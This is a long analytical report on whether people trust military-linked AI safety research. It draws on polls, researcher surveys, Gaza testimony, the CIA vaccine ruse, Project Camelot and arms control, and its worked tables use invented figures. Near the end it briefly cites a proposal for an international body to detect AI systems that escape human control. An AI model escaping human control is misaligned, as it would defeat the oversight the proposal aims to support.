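A government can also pressure a research institute before the institute has found anything unwelcome. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, is a charity that depends heavily on public money. In 2024, the government agreed to give it £100 million over five years. The institute worked on health and the environment as well as defence and national security.

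In July 2025, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote to the institute's chair and called for defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities" to become its core work. He suggested that this required new leadership and indicated that the government might review the institute's long-term funding. The institute is a charity, and its trustees have a legal duty to pursue its purposes. It is hard for them to weigh a minister's proposal freely when he can take away much of their income, although a minister is entitled to ask what public money is for and Kyle could not order researchers to change a result.

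The following month, a group of staff complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. They accused the leadership of misusing public funds, overseeing a toxic working culture and failing to deliver the charity's mission, and warned that the institute could collapse if the government withdrew its funding. The complaint shows that staff could report bad news to a body outside both the institute and the ministry that funded it. It was mainly about how the institute was run, so it is not evidence that staff as a whole objected to defence work.

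In September, the chief executive, Jean Innes, announced that she would step down, and the institute committed to doing more on defence and security. Staff had long been unhappy with the leadership, so Kyle's letter may not have been the only reason for her departure. The new direction matters more for the choice of research questions, since a researcher studying how AI fails in hospitals may now have a weaker claim on the institute's money than one studying how it fails on a battlefield. It does not show that anyone changed a finding.

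## What the public and AI researchers think of military-linked research

Few Americans have followed the disputes over military AI closely. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, on 25 February 2026, the day after Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reported that 12% had heard "a lot" about the dispute and 56% had heard not much or nothing. In September, Mother Jones' *Killer AI is already here* (2026) reported on a poll by the Institute for Global Affairs and YouGov, in which 8% had heard "a lot" about the military's use of AI in the war with Iran. People who know little about a subject are more easily swayed by the wording of a poll question.

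Four more polls followed in March. Two came from groups that campaign on technology policy, Demand Progress (2026) and Americans for Responsible Innovation (*National Tracking Poll*, 2026). For *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), Change Research asked registered voters which side they took. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covered AI more broadly, including its military use, and its interviewers called random phone numbers.

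| Poll, 2026 | Sample (US) | What people were asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF, 25 February | 1,976 adults | Whether AI companies may restrict uses or must give the military full access | 53% may restrict, 29% full access |
| Demand Progress, 6–8 March | 1,251 likely voters | Whether the government should be able to compel unrestricted access for military operations | 53% no |
| ARI, 6–8 March | 2,200 adults | What the government should do if a company refuses to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons | 41% negotiate, 12% require it, 16% ban the company, 31% not sure |
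| Change Research, 8–12 March | 1,541 registered voters | Whether they side with Anthropic or Hegseth | Nearly half with Anthropic |
| Quinnipiac University, 19–23 March | 1,397 adults | Whether they support the military using AI to select targets | 51% oppose, 36% support |

About half of Americans took the company's side when a poll offered two options. ARI's poll also let people choose negotiation, and nearly a third said they were not sure. Even so, 28% in ARI's poll wanted to force the company or ban it, close to the 29% in ITIF's poll who wanted the military to have full access. A fairly steady minority seems to firmly support compelling the company, while the rest of the public is less settled.

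Opinions on the dispute also followed party lines. In ITIF's poll, 57% of Democrats opposed using emergency laws to force a company to comply, while 54% of Republicans supported it. The parties agreed much more about the weapons, with 81% of each saying a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. People's views of Anthropic may therefore reflect their opinion of the Trump administration more than their opinion of AI safety.

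Age made a large difference too. Quinnipiac found that members of Generation Z, born from 1997 on, opposed letting AI select military targets by 69% to 24%. Among people born before 1946, 47% supported it and 32% opposed it.

### Trust in the military and trust in its research

None of ARI's ten questions was about whether people would believe a safety study paid for by the Pentagon. The closest was about how much they trust the federal government to use AI surveillance tools without abusing them. About 27% had a great deal or a fair amount of trust, and 60% had little or none. But that question is about the government's conduct, and someone who expects the Pentagon to misuse surveillance might still believe its engineers when they report that a drone keeps crashing.

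ITIF's poll came closer to asking about assessors when it asked whom people trusted on AI decisions. An independent scientific or ethics review board came first with 22%, the military and AI companies had 14% each, and 25% of people were not sure. Respondents seem to have given only their first choice, so the other 86% do not necessarily distrust the military. The result is only mildly encouraging for people who want independent assessment.

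People can also approve of military research but oppose using the results. In the same poll, 49% wanted the United States to research AI-controlled weapons without deploying them. Another 21% supported deployment, and 13% opposed even the research. Many people who oppose deploying such weapons might therefore support research into how they fail.

For *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025 and found that 46.5% supported federal funding for research involving AI and 52.1% supported industry funding. The researchers had told respondents that AI can be used in military programmes, but "federal funding" also includes grants from civilian science agencies, so support for Pentagon funding could be higher or lower than 46.5%. Support for funding research also does not show that people would believe the results.

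An earlier survey in the same series, from 2022, asked which institutions people trusted to keep society's best interest in mind when developing AI. The figures were 23.2% for university scientists and 17.8% for scientists in industry (University of Wisconsin-Madison, 2025). The comparison is rough, but people seem to trust scientists somewhat less when they work for a company rather than a university. Most people did not express much trust in either group.

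In a 2018 survey, published in 2019, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults how much confidence they had in various organisations to develop AI in the public's best interests. Only university researchers scored higher than the US military, and by a small margin, as Aiken, Kagan and Page noted in *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (2020).

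The gap between that result and the military's 14% in 2026 doesn't necessarily mean that trust has collapsed, because people in the 2018 survey rated each organisation separately, while ITIF seems to have counted favourites. Someone who trusted universities a great deal and the military a fair amount would have raised the military's score in the 2018 survey but not in ITIF's.

American results may not carry over to other countries. The Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, in which 75–80% of people in China, Indonesia and Thailand thought AI products offered more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Those figures are about AI in general, and people who like AI products may still distrust an army that uses them.

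### What AI researchers think

AI researchers trust the military much less than the public does. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences, conducted in September and October 2019. Of the 3,030 people contacted around the world, 524 answered at least some of the questions. They rated how much they would trust each organisation to shape advanced AI in the public's best interests, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal of trust). The public's ratings below come from the 2018 survey, which used a similar scale but slightly different questions.

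| Organisation | AI researchers, 2019 | American public, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| US military | 0.73 (researchers working in the US) | 1.56 |
| United Nations | 1.74 | 1.06 |

AI researchers and the American public rank these organisations in opposite orders. Researchers gave their highest ratings, above 2, to scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations. If trust in an institution carries over to its findings, a neutral international assessor would convince researchers more easily than the public, a military assessor would convince the public more easily, and no single assessor would be the most credible to both.

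Researchers distrusted the military, but how strongly they opposed working for it depended on the use. Zhang and colleagues asked them whether other researchers in their country should work on three military uses of AI. For lethal autonomous weapons, 58% were strongly opposed, compared with 20% for surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and 6% for military logistics, which had slightly more support than opposition overall. Nearly a third said they would resign, or threaten to, if their own organisation decided to work on autonomous weapons.

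Safety research for the military was not one of the three uses. In a separate question, 68% said the field should prioritize AI safety more than it did at the time, but that does not show what they would think of safety work on a weapon. Some might see testing a targeting model as a way to protect civilians, and others as work on the weapon itself.

To test how much the purpose of a project matters, Aiken and colleagues emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at American companies between March and May 2020 and got 160 responses. Of those who gave a general view of Pentagon-funded AI work, 38% were positive, nearly 40% neutral, and fewer than a quarter negative.

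The survey included an experiment in which each person read about one randomly chosen Pentagon contract. When the contract was to predict extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States, 86% were willing to work on it, compared with 42% when it was to make American soldiers more effective in battle with augmented reality headsets.

The groups were small, with 21 people reading about disaster relief and 19 about the battlefield. The percentages therefore correspond to 18 people and 8 people. The difference is 44 percentage points, and its approximate 95% confidence interval is:

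44 ± 1.96 × √(0.86 × 0.14 ÷ 21 + 0.42 × 0.58 ÷ 19) × 100 = 44 ± 27

The true gap could be anywhere from about 17 to 71 points, so the purpose matters, but how much is uncertain. The 4% response rate is also a problem, because people with strong views about the Pentagon may have been more or less likely to reply.

The contract conditions that protect independence might not win over many who object. When Aiken and colleagues asked what would make people more willing to do Pentagon work, the most popular answer was a global benefit such as humanitarian relief. A majority also chose funding limited to basic research, and just over 40% chose a stronger Pentagon commitment to safety and security. Fewer chose looser restrictions on publishing. This fits the earlier finding that their main worry was harm.

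Some respondents worried about independence. One complained that a Pentagon contract needs "very specific outcomes" and that the work would be wasted if the results were unexpected. This concern is similar to the fear that a customer will not accept bad news.

The survey also provides some of the best evidence that people distinguish the military from the research it funds. Only a minority trusted the US military to develop AI in the public interest, yet a majority had a favourable view of DARPA. A researcher may like DARPA for its record in basic science, or for its grants, without wanting generals to decide how AI develops. Someone who views a funder favourably may still doubt a particular finding.

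A larger 2021 survey by the research organisation RAND had similar results. According to CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*, most of the 1,178 software engineers who responded were comfortable with a wide variety of military uses of AI, but 71% were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised. The engineers were also less comfortable with uses that caused more destruction. The larger sample makes it less likely that the Georgetown survey's results were due to chance. However, RAND's response rate was only 1.1%, so the engineers who replied may still differ from those who didn't.

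The RAND survey measured how comfortable respondents were with a use of AI, which is easier to express than willingness to work on it. All three surveys of researchers and engineers also predate ChatGPT's release and came long before the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with AI companies, so they could not cover attitudes toward a company that both sells the military a model and vouches for its safety.

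### What readers do with a funding disclosure

The Pentagon helped pay for two of these three surveys. RAND's data safeguarding plan for *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide* lists two Pentagon offices as the funders, including what was then the Pentagon's AI centre. Zhang and colleagues disclosed a grant from the Minerva Research Initiative, the Pentagon's social science programme.

Rejecting all military-funded research would mean discarding some of the best evidence that AI researchers distrust the military. It would make more sense to discount the two surveys by different amounts. The Pentagon would have welcomed RAND's finding that engineers are comfortable with many military uses of AI, so readers might examine that survey's sample and wording with extra care. The Pentagon had less reason to want the low trust that Zhang and colleagues reported.

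Experiments can test whether readers make such distinctions, and the best-known example again comes from medicine. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues asked American doctors to judge short summaries of trials of invented drugs. Some trials had rigorous designs and others had weak ones. The researchers also varied the funding statement at random, so the same summary could name a company, the National Institutes of Health (NIH, the US government's medical research agency), or no funder.

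The doctors were more willing to prescribe drugs that had done well in rigorous trials. But when the summary named a company as the funder, they rated the trial as less rigorous, had less confidence in its results, and were less willing to prescribe the drug. This happened with both strong and weak trials.

The doctors still weighed the evidence, but disclosing the funding lowered their opinion of sound work. That may have been reasonable, since the standard checks can miss the bias that Cochrane found in company-funded studies. If the doctors made a mistake, it was to rate the trial as less rigorous, because its methods were the same whoever had paid.

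It is hard to predict from this how readers would react to a military funder. The Pentagon is a government agency, like the NIH, but it is also a customer with an interest in the product. An American who trusts the armed forces might find its name reassuring, while an AI researcher might react as the doctors did to a drug company.

The military experiments described so far did not measure trust in research findings. Aiken and colleagues named the Pentagon as the funder in every version of their experiment and asked people whether they would do the work, not whether they would believe the results. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, studied what shapes American servicemembers' trust in AI for strategic decisions, rather than their trust in research about it. He used a conjoint experiment, in which people judge options whose features vary at random.

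Disclosure also has no effect on people who never see it. Only 17% of respondents in the Aiken survey always knew who was funding the projects they worked on. Someone reading a news story about a safety test is unlikely to know more unless the journalist mentions the funder.

### An experiment on AI safety claims

Researchers could adapt the doctors' trial by asking people to read a short report on whether a model can tell civilian vehicles from military ones in drone footage. They would randomly vary the report's funder, test quality and verdict. The report would name a civilian science agency as the funder, name the Pentagon office buying the model, or name no funder. The test would either be sound, using randomly chosen images the model had not seen before, or flawed, using some images the model had already seen in training. The verdict would be "safe" or "unsafe".

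The main result would be how the Pentagon's name affects people's belief in sound and flawed tests. The table uses invented figures to show two possible outcomes for a "safe" verdict.

| Readers who accept the verdict | Sound test | Flawed test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No funder named | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Pentagon named, readers look harder at the evidence | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| Pentagon named, readers distrust everything | 55% | 35% | 20 points |

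In the second row, the disclosure prompts people to notice the flaw. In the third, they mark down both tests equally. To distinguish the two, the researchers would need to detect a 10-point change in the gap. By the same standards as in the earlier estimates of sample size, each of the four groups involved would need roughly:

n = 7.84 × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.65) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 720 people

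That is nearly 2,900 people, which is feasible for a survey of the public. It would be much harder with AI researchers, since Zhang and colleagues got only 524 responses. Each researcher would have to judge several reports, as in a conjoint experiment.

Readers' reactions to "unsafe" verdicts would provide a second test. Readers who consider the buying office's interests should discount its "safe" verdicts more than its "unsafe" ones, while readers who distrust the military in general would discount both.

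These results would not show whether the distrust was deserved. To find out, the researchers could use real reports from the experiment proposed earlier, in which laboratories test systems with planted faults. They could score each reader's belief that a system is safe by its squared distance from the truth, counting a safe system as 1 and an unsafe one as 0.

Suppose that naming the Pentagon lowers a reader's belief in every "safe" verdict from 90% to 70%. The reader's squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.09 when the system is safe and falls from 0.81 to 0.49 when it is unsafe. The disclosure therefore reduces the average error only if more than 20% of the systems that pass are unsafe. In the earlier invented example, about 8% of the systems the careful assessor passed were unsafe, so the disclosure would make its readers less accurate. For the customer-friendly assessor the share was about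 21%, so its readers would become slightly more accurate.

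## How people exposed to military force see safety claims

The doctors and poll respondents in these studies judged research from a distance. People who live where an army uses a targeting system have more at stake, and they may mean something different by "safe". A robot that enters a building in place of a soldier makes the soldier safer, but its effect on the safety of the people inside depends on whom the army is looking for and what the robot does when it finds them. *Gaza and Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the Palestinian newspaper Al-Quds, argues that the real question about AI is now "For whom does it work" rather than what it can do.

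Suppose an army uses an AI system to identify 100 fighters and bombs each of them at home. Each home contains four other people, none of them fighters, and every strike kills everyone inside. These figures are invented.

| | System is right 95% of the time | System is always right |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters killed | 95 | 100 |
| People killed because the system mistook them for fighters | 5 | 0 |
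| Other people killed in the homes | 400 | 400 |
| Civilians as a share of the dead | 81% | 80% |

A relative of one of the 400 could accept the 95% figure and still reject the claim that the system is safe, even if engineers raised the figure to 100%. The test measured how well the system identifies fighters, but most of the civilians died because the army chose to bomb homes.

According to Qantara's *A new era of automated violence*, an Israeli tool nicknamed "Where's Daddy?" tracks the phone of a person on a target list and triggers a strike once he gets home, often at night when his family is with him.

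A resident who expects the army to attack regardless still has reason to prefer the more accurate system, since it would spare five people in this example, but she can prefer it without calling it safe.

### What people in Gaza report

There is little direct evidence of how residents see such systems. The evidence below comes from Gaza and Jerusalem, and most of it is about being watched rather than being asked to believe a test result.

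Nearly two-thirds of people polled in Gaza weeks before the ceasefire of October 2025 believed that the Israeli government was constantly watching them. Mohammed Mhawish, a Palestinian journalist who left Gaza in 2024, cites the poll, by the Palestinian research organisation the Institute for Social and Economic Progress, in *Life in Gaza under Israel's all-encompassing surveillance regime*. He also describes reaching an Israeli checkpoint in April 2024 with his wife and small son, having rehearsed what he would say and leave out. A soldier had him look into a camera, then called him by his full name while his identity card was still in his pocket. He was frightened because the system had identified him correctly.

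A political analyst in Gaza City told a researcher, whose article Qantara published, that an Israeli intelligence officer had phoned him in late October 2023, soon after the Hamas attacks that killed 1,139 people in Israel. He said the officer complimented him on the flowers by his kitchen window, gave him 30 minutes to leave, and named neighbours for him to warn. The researcher took the call as proof that privacy no longer existed, though an army could present it as proof that it takes care to spare civilians.

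Other people fear that a machine will misidentify them. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the same researcher interviewed people who had fled to Egypt and others still in Gaza. Displaced people told one another not to carry branches for firewood, in case a ground robot mistook one for a weapon. When they heard a drone, groups broke up and people walked on alone. The fear changes how people behave, whether or not they are right about the machine. The article asserts that the robots match the shapes of objects against a model of weapons, but it gives no technical evidence for this.

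In the Responsible Statecraft interview *Israel's all-seeing eye is the stealthiest cruelty of all in Gaza*, Mhawish said people changed SIM cards, avoided repeating a route and hesitated before gathering. They did not know what criteria the system used and could not correct false assumptions about themselves. A published error rate might reassure people who fear a mistake, if they believed it, but not those who fear that the army will correctly identify them, for instance as journalists, and attack them for it. Mhawish says Israel bombed his home because of his reporting.

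People can also reject a milder technology because they object to its purpose. In July 2017, Israel gave in to protests in Jerusalem and replaced metal detectors with smart cameras. A protester told Amnesty International that the cameras played "exactly the same role" but were less visible (*Surveillance stifles activism*). The protests ended two days later, after Israel removed the cameras too.

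Palestinian analysts extend this distrust to the companies. *AI for War* (Fatafta, 2025), a brief for the Palestinian policy network Al-Shabaka, argues that American technology companies present themselves as ethical innovators and that this image has collapsed in Gaza. Dima Samaro, a Palestinian lawyer, told Inter Press Service that Lavender, an Israeli system that scores people on how likely they are to be militants, had reportedly marked more than 37,000 people for assassination using "flawed metadata and biased algorithms". According to Qantara, Israeli companies advertise surveillance products at trade shows as "field-tested", which may reassure foreign buyers but may sound to residents like an admission that the products were tested on them. Fathallah, a Cambridge scholar, argues that Israel has used Palestinians as test subjects for surveillance and weapons for more than fifty years.

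Mhawish and the Palestinian analysts are campaigning against these systems or have suffered under them, so they are not representative of Gaza's population. Qantara does not give the number of interviews, and people who reached Egypt may differ from those who could not. Neither its article nor Mhawish's interview reports how residents react when given a system's accuracy rate.

One reason for the gap is that residents rarely see the claims that the army or its suppliers make about accuracy. Samaro said that most information about the systems comes from Israeli whistleblowers and Western reporters, and that more than 230 journalists had been killed in Gaza since October 2023. Human Rights Watch assessed four Israeli digital tools using official statements, material the army had published, media reports, and interviews with experts and journalists. Its *Gaza* (2024) warned that the tools might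 be causing unlawful deaths instead of reducing harm to civilians, but that is the judgement of an outside organisation. Asking residents for their views by phone is also difficult, because many of them believe their phones are used to spy on them. One of Qantara's interviewees said they could not switch the phone off because it was how they found out who was still alive.

Polling in Gaza is nonetheless possible. AWRAD's *Public Opinion and Living Conditions among Gaza Palestinians amid Escalating Humanitarian Crisis* reports a survey that 22 trained interviewers carried out in three days in May 2025, during a total blockade on aid. PCPSR's *Surviving Gaza* (2026) describes another survey, from October 2025, that covered food, displacement and rebuilding. In such a survey, a pollster could also ask whether people would believe a report that a targeting system rarely makes mistakes, and vary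 the report's stated author. People with more urgent needs might find the question absurd, and some would be afraid to answer it.

### The CIA's vaccination campaign

Medicine offers better evidence of how a military or intelligence operation affects trust in other people's work. In 2010, the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was hiding in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and wanted DNA from the children living there to compare with his late sister's. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, who hired junior health workers without telling them the real purpose. In March 2011, they began giving hepatitis B vaccine to children in a poor part of the city, and a few weeks later moved to the rich suburb where the compound stood. A nurse allegedly got inside, but it is still unclear whether the team obtained any DNA. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and The Guardian exposed the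 ruse on 11 July.

Islamist groups had long claimed that vaccination was a plot to sterilise Muslims. The Pakistani Taliban could now point to a real plot, and an edict of June 2012 cited Afridi as proof that polio workers might be spies. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2021) measured the combined effect of the plot's exposure and the propaganda on vaccination.

The two economists compared children born at different times in different districts. Parents in Pakistan usually decide about the first polio dose in the first three months of a child's life. For children born after July 2011, they made that decision knowing about the ruse, while for those born before March 2011, most had already made it. The economists also expected the propaganda to reach and persuade more parents where Islamist parties were popular, so they used those parties' share of the 2008 vote to rank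 the districts. In its simplest form, the method, called difference-in-differences, is a subtraction:

effect = (change in vaccination where Islamist support was high) − (change where it was low)

The subtraction removes lasting differences between districts, such as wealth, and changes that affected the whole country equally. The data came from a household survey covering 18,795 children under two in 115 districts. To avoid relying on parents' memories, the economists counted a vaccination only if the interviewer saw it on the child's card.

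| First dose of vaccine | Average rate | Fall for each standard deviation of extra Islamist support | Fall as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polio | 42.0% | 5.8 points | 14% |
| Diphtheria, pertussis and tetanus | 45.3% | 5.4 points | 12% |
| Measles | 27.8% | 5.4 points | 19% |

A standard deviation measures how much support varied between districts. With the usual margin of error, the fall in polio vaccination could be anywhere from about 2 to 10 points. Vaccination fell by between 23% and 39% in districts with high Islamist support (the 90th percentile) relative to those with low support (the 10th). Each standard deviation of extra support also went with about 0.8 more polio cases per district, almost as many as the average number of cases.

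As far as the economists know, the vaccine in the sham campaign was safe, so the news gave parents no evidence against the polio or measles vaccine. Parents did learn that some of the people who offered vaccines had lied about why they had come. Polio and diphtheria vaccination rates fell about 3 points more for girls than for boys, which fits the rumour that vaccines were meant to sterilise girls in particular. Parents in districts with more Islamist support also became less likely to consult a doctor or other formal health worker when a child was ill.

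Official records don't show fewer or smaller vaccination drives in those districts, and the results hardly changed when the economists took the drives into account, so less frequent visits by health workers are unlikely to explain the results. The Taliban's killings of health workers began only in July 2012, after nearly all the children in the sample had been born.

The study measures how much further vaccination fell in some districts than in others, so it would miss any loss of trust that was the same everywhere. It leaves out the tribal areas on the Afghan border, where the violence was worst. It also assumes that vaccination trends would have stayed similar across districts without the news. They were similar beforehand, which supports the assumption but can't prove it. Finally, the study cannot cleanly separate the effect of the CIA's ruse from the effect of the Taliban's propaganda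 about it. Vaccination fell most where people did not rely on mainstream media, which had covered the ruse well and generally supported vaccines. That suggests the propaganda caused much of the decline, though the data on media habits date from 2013, after the event.

For AI safety work, the study is evidence about deception, which is different from a laboratory openly declaring a Pentagon grant. The closest parallel would be a team that told villagers it was checking a system for harm to civilians but used its visits to collect targeting data. In Global Issues' *The Lesson from Gaza Is Clear* (2025), Samaro makes a similar accusation about aid in Gaza. She says that UG Solutions, a firm staffed by former American soldiers, uses drones to scan Palestinians at aid distribution sites. If residents believe that, they have a reason to avoid anyone who arrives offering protection and asking questions.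 Most of the vaccinators whom Pakistani parents turned away had never worked for the CIA, and residents could likewise turn away honest assessors because of someone else's deception.

### Project Camelot

The US Army's Project Camelot, begun in 1964, hid its sponsor from the scholars it hoped to recruit in Chile. It was a study of what causes "internal war" in developing countries and how governments could prevent it. A research office at American University in Washington ran it, reportedly with $6 million for three to four years. *Project Camelot and Military Sponsorship of Social Science Research* (Hunt, 2007) called the project's scope and funding unprecedented.

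*A Year After Camelot* (Diuguid, 1966) reconstructs what happened in Santiago. Hugo Nuttini, a Chilean-born professor at the University of Pittsburgh, arrived in April 1965 and told Chilean social scientists about large salaries and support from leading American professors. Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist teaching in the city, had already received a written invitation to join the project and knew who was behind it. He told his colleagues, and one of them confronted Nuttini at a lunch on 23 April. In June, the Communist newspaper El Siglo began publishing the project's plan. The Chilean parliament investigated, the American ambassador complained that he had learned of the project from the press, and the Pentagon cancelled it in July.

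Much of the harm from Project Camelot fell on other researchers. The head of the University of Chile's journalism school had to cancel an opinion survey because early inquiries suggested that people would not cooperate. The few polls that continued had many more refusals, especially among educated people. In August 1965, a national poll found that only 16% of those interviewed had heard of Camelot, but they were the most educated 16% and all of them denounced it. The pollster, Eduardo Hamuy, had helped expose the project, so his result warrants some caution.

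Diuguid relied on conversations and documents, so he could not measure the damage as the economists did in Pakistan. He also found that the damage was limited. Chile placed no official restrictions on foreign research, American academics kept coming, and the ambassador thought the long-term effects were milder than he had expected. Approaching Chilean scholars had been enough to cause the scandal, even though the evidence suggested that the Army had never seriously considered carrying out the study in Chile.

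Camelot was closer to ordinary research funding than the CIA's ruse was, because its staff meant to do real social science. But it does not show that military money alone discredits a project. Galtung wrote that he refused because the plan leaned towards American military intervention and treated Latin Americans as objects for outsiders to study, not because the Army was paying. Raúl Urzúa, a Chilean sociologist who also declined, said it was difficult for a Chilean to join a project with political aims in which a foreign country intervened. Disclosing the sponsor at the start would have removed the deceit but would not have answered these objections. An AI laboratory that declares its Pentagon grant could face the same objections in a country where American forces operate.

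### The Human Terrain System

From 2007, the US Army's Human Terrain System openly placed anthropologists and other social scientists with combat brigades in Iraq and Afghanistan to help commanders understand local people. Time reported in 2009 that the programme employed more than 500 people, and ASIS International's *Anthropology and the Army* (2010) put its cost at $130 million or more.

Villagers could usually see that the interviewers had come with soldiers, but had no way of seeing what would happen to their answers. In 2007, the American Anthropological Association warned that commanders might use the fieldwork to choose targets, which would break its rule against harming the people anthropologists study. It also feared that the programme would endanger other anthropologists by linking them with American military operations. After a two-year investigation, an association commission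 concluded in 2009 that the programme "can no longer be considered a legitimate professional exercise of anthropology", as Inside Higher Ed reported. One reason was that the research took place in a "potentially coercive environment", where villagers may not feel free to refuse questions from someone who arrives with an armed patrol. The commission's members stressed that they were not ruling out all work for the military.

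Defenders of the programme argued that it reduced harm, because a commander who knows that two families are fighting over water is less likely to mistake their quarrel for an insurgency and send troops. That is plausible, but ASIS International found the benefits harder to calculate than the cost. A fall in violence after a team arrived would not show that the team had caused it, because the Army might have sent teams to places where fighting was about to ease. To measure the effect, the Army would have needed to compare similar districts with and without teams, before and after the teams arrived, as the economists did in Pakistan.

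Defenders also had some reason to complain about the quality of the debate. Pierce and Kerr (2012) observed that most published assessments drew on arguments from people with no direct experience of the teams. But not all critics were academics who disliked the Army. *All Our Eggs in a Broken Basket* (2009), a paper in a US defence archive, argued that the programme was undermining the military's own long-term ability to understand other cultures.

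Like the teams, the cleared engineers whom OpenAI may send to military commands work openly inside a fighting organisation. But an engineer studies a model and may never meet a villager. Her work raises the anthropologists' problem of consent only when she uses data about residents, which a realistic test would probably require. Human Rights Watch found that Israeli tools used Palestinians' personal data for machine learning as well as for identifying targets. A person whose phone records helped train or test a system has taken part in research without agreeing to it.

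### What might earn belief

Local people sometimes believe outsiders when someone they already trust vouches for them. From mid-2012, Pakistani vaccinators enlisted religious leaders and carried books and videos explaining that vaccines were safe and in keeping with Islam. Vaccination fell less among children born after that point. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann think the endorsements may explain this recovery, but the endorsements were not assigned at random, so something else could have caused it. In Chile, an American researcher was surveying 5,000 pupils at Catholic schools when Camelot put his study at risk. The study survived after the Santiago archbishopric wrote to the pupils' parents.

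The clergy in both countries vouched for work that others had done. A local monitor of a targeting system would also need to check the work, and could expose a false claim with a fairly small sample of strikes. Suppose an army says its system wrongly identifies 5% of the people it attacks, and gives monitors a complete list of strikes. The monitors pick 60 at random and find that nine hit people with no link to the fighting. If the army's figure were right, the monitors would expect to find about three, and the chance of finding nine or more would be about 0.3%.

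Such monitors would have to protect their witnesses and be independent of both the army and any armed group that controls the area, since that group has its own interest in the count. After the deans of 12 American public health schools protested in January 2013, the White House announced that the CIA had promised not to use vaccination programmes as cover again. An army could make a similar promise about monitors' records, but residents might doubt that it could keep the records safe. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) draws on personal data about Gaza's residents that the Israeli military had put online, apparently by mistake.

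The army could also publish figures on civilian harm. These would have to cover everyone killed or injured, because a count of identification errors alone would leave out the 400 people in the homes. Some experimental evidence suggests that publishing results can help. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann cite a 2020 study of dispute resolution in Pakistan by Daron Acemoglu and others, in which people who received good news about the state's effectiveness came to trust it more. But settling disputes is a service, and people may respond differently to statistics from an army that is bombing them, especially since they would have little reason to believe figures that were always good.

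Mhawish complains that nobody in Gaza can correct a mistake the system has made about them. An army could offer redress by letting people challenge their records through a lawyer or a neutral body such as the Red Cross, though it would resist telling a real fighter that he was on a list. It could also compensate families after a wrongful strike. A promise to pay makes an army's claim of accuracy more believable, because the army loses money if the claim is false. If it pays for each misidentified person, an army that is wrong in 5% of 1,000 strikes makes 50 payments, and one that is wrong in 20% makes 200. The difference may be too small to matter to a rich army, and a public admission of fault could be worth more to the families than the money.

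Redress may also come too late to prevent lasting distrust. In the Tuskegee study, American doctors withheld syphilis treatment from Black men to observe the disease. Research found that Black men living nearby used formal medicine less after the public learned of the study. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann note that in similar cases of medical abuse, distrust has lasted for generations.

An army could test whether monitors, harm figures or compensation make a difference by introducing them in some districts before others, in random order. An independent pollster could then ask residents in both groups of districts whether they believed the army's account of a recent strike. The pollster should also ask whether they felt safer, since people who came to trust the harm figures might learn from them that their fear was justified.

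## Whether rival states believe each other's safety research

A government that doubts a rival's safety claims is better equipped to check them than residents of Gaza are, since it has its own laboratories and spies. It also has more reason to suspect a trick. Suppose an army announces that its AI missile-warning system will not mistake a satellite launch for an attack. If the enemy believes this, both countries are safer, because the enemy has less reason to fear an accidental strike and prepare to fire first. An army with an unreliable system would also want to be believed, so it would make the same announcement.

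People who think assessment should belong to no side argue that a finding meant to reassure a rival state has to come from a neutral body. The rival can't see how careful a national assessor is, but it does see that the assessor's government pays the assessor, controls what the assessor may publish, and wants the system to pass.

In the earlier invented example, the careful assessor passed 95% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10% chance that the other country's assessor works like this and a 90% chance that it passes everything. A "safe" verdict then multiplies the rival's odds of safety by:

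(0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 1) = 1.08

This raises the rival's confidence only from 70% to about 72%. If the rival thought a neutral body was 90% likely to be careful, the same verdict from that body would raise the rival's confidence to about 89%, even if both assessors had run identical tests.

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) similarly propose an international monitoring body to detect AI systems that escape human control. It would be independent of AI developers and of any single country's jurisdiction, and they think philanthropists could pay for it at first.

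A neutral body could still know too little about weapons, or both states could refuse it access. Arms control offers some evidence on both problems, because rivals have had to judge each other's claims about nuclear and chemical weapons for decades.

### Listening for nuclear tests

An underground nuclear explosion sends out seismic waves that other countries can detect. Around 1960, the Pentagon's research agency began Vela Uniform, a programme to help scientists tell these waves from those of earthquakes. It paid for much of the growth of academic seismology and for a network of about 120 standard seismograph stations around the world. Researchers in many countries could study the records, so they could use data from the Pentagon's instruments without relying on its interpretation.

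The network had no stations in the Soviet Union, which made it harder to estimate the size of Soviet tests. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and American officials accused Moscow of exceeding the limit. Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion from its magnitude, roughly as follows:

magnitude = a + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

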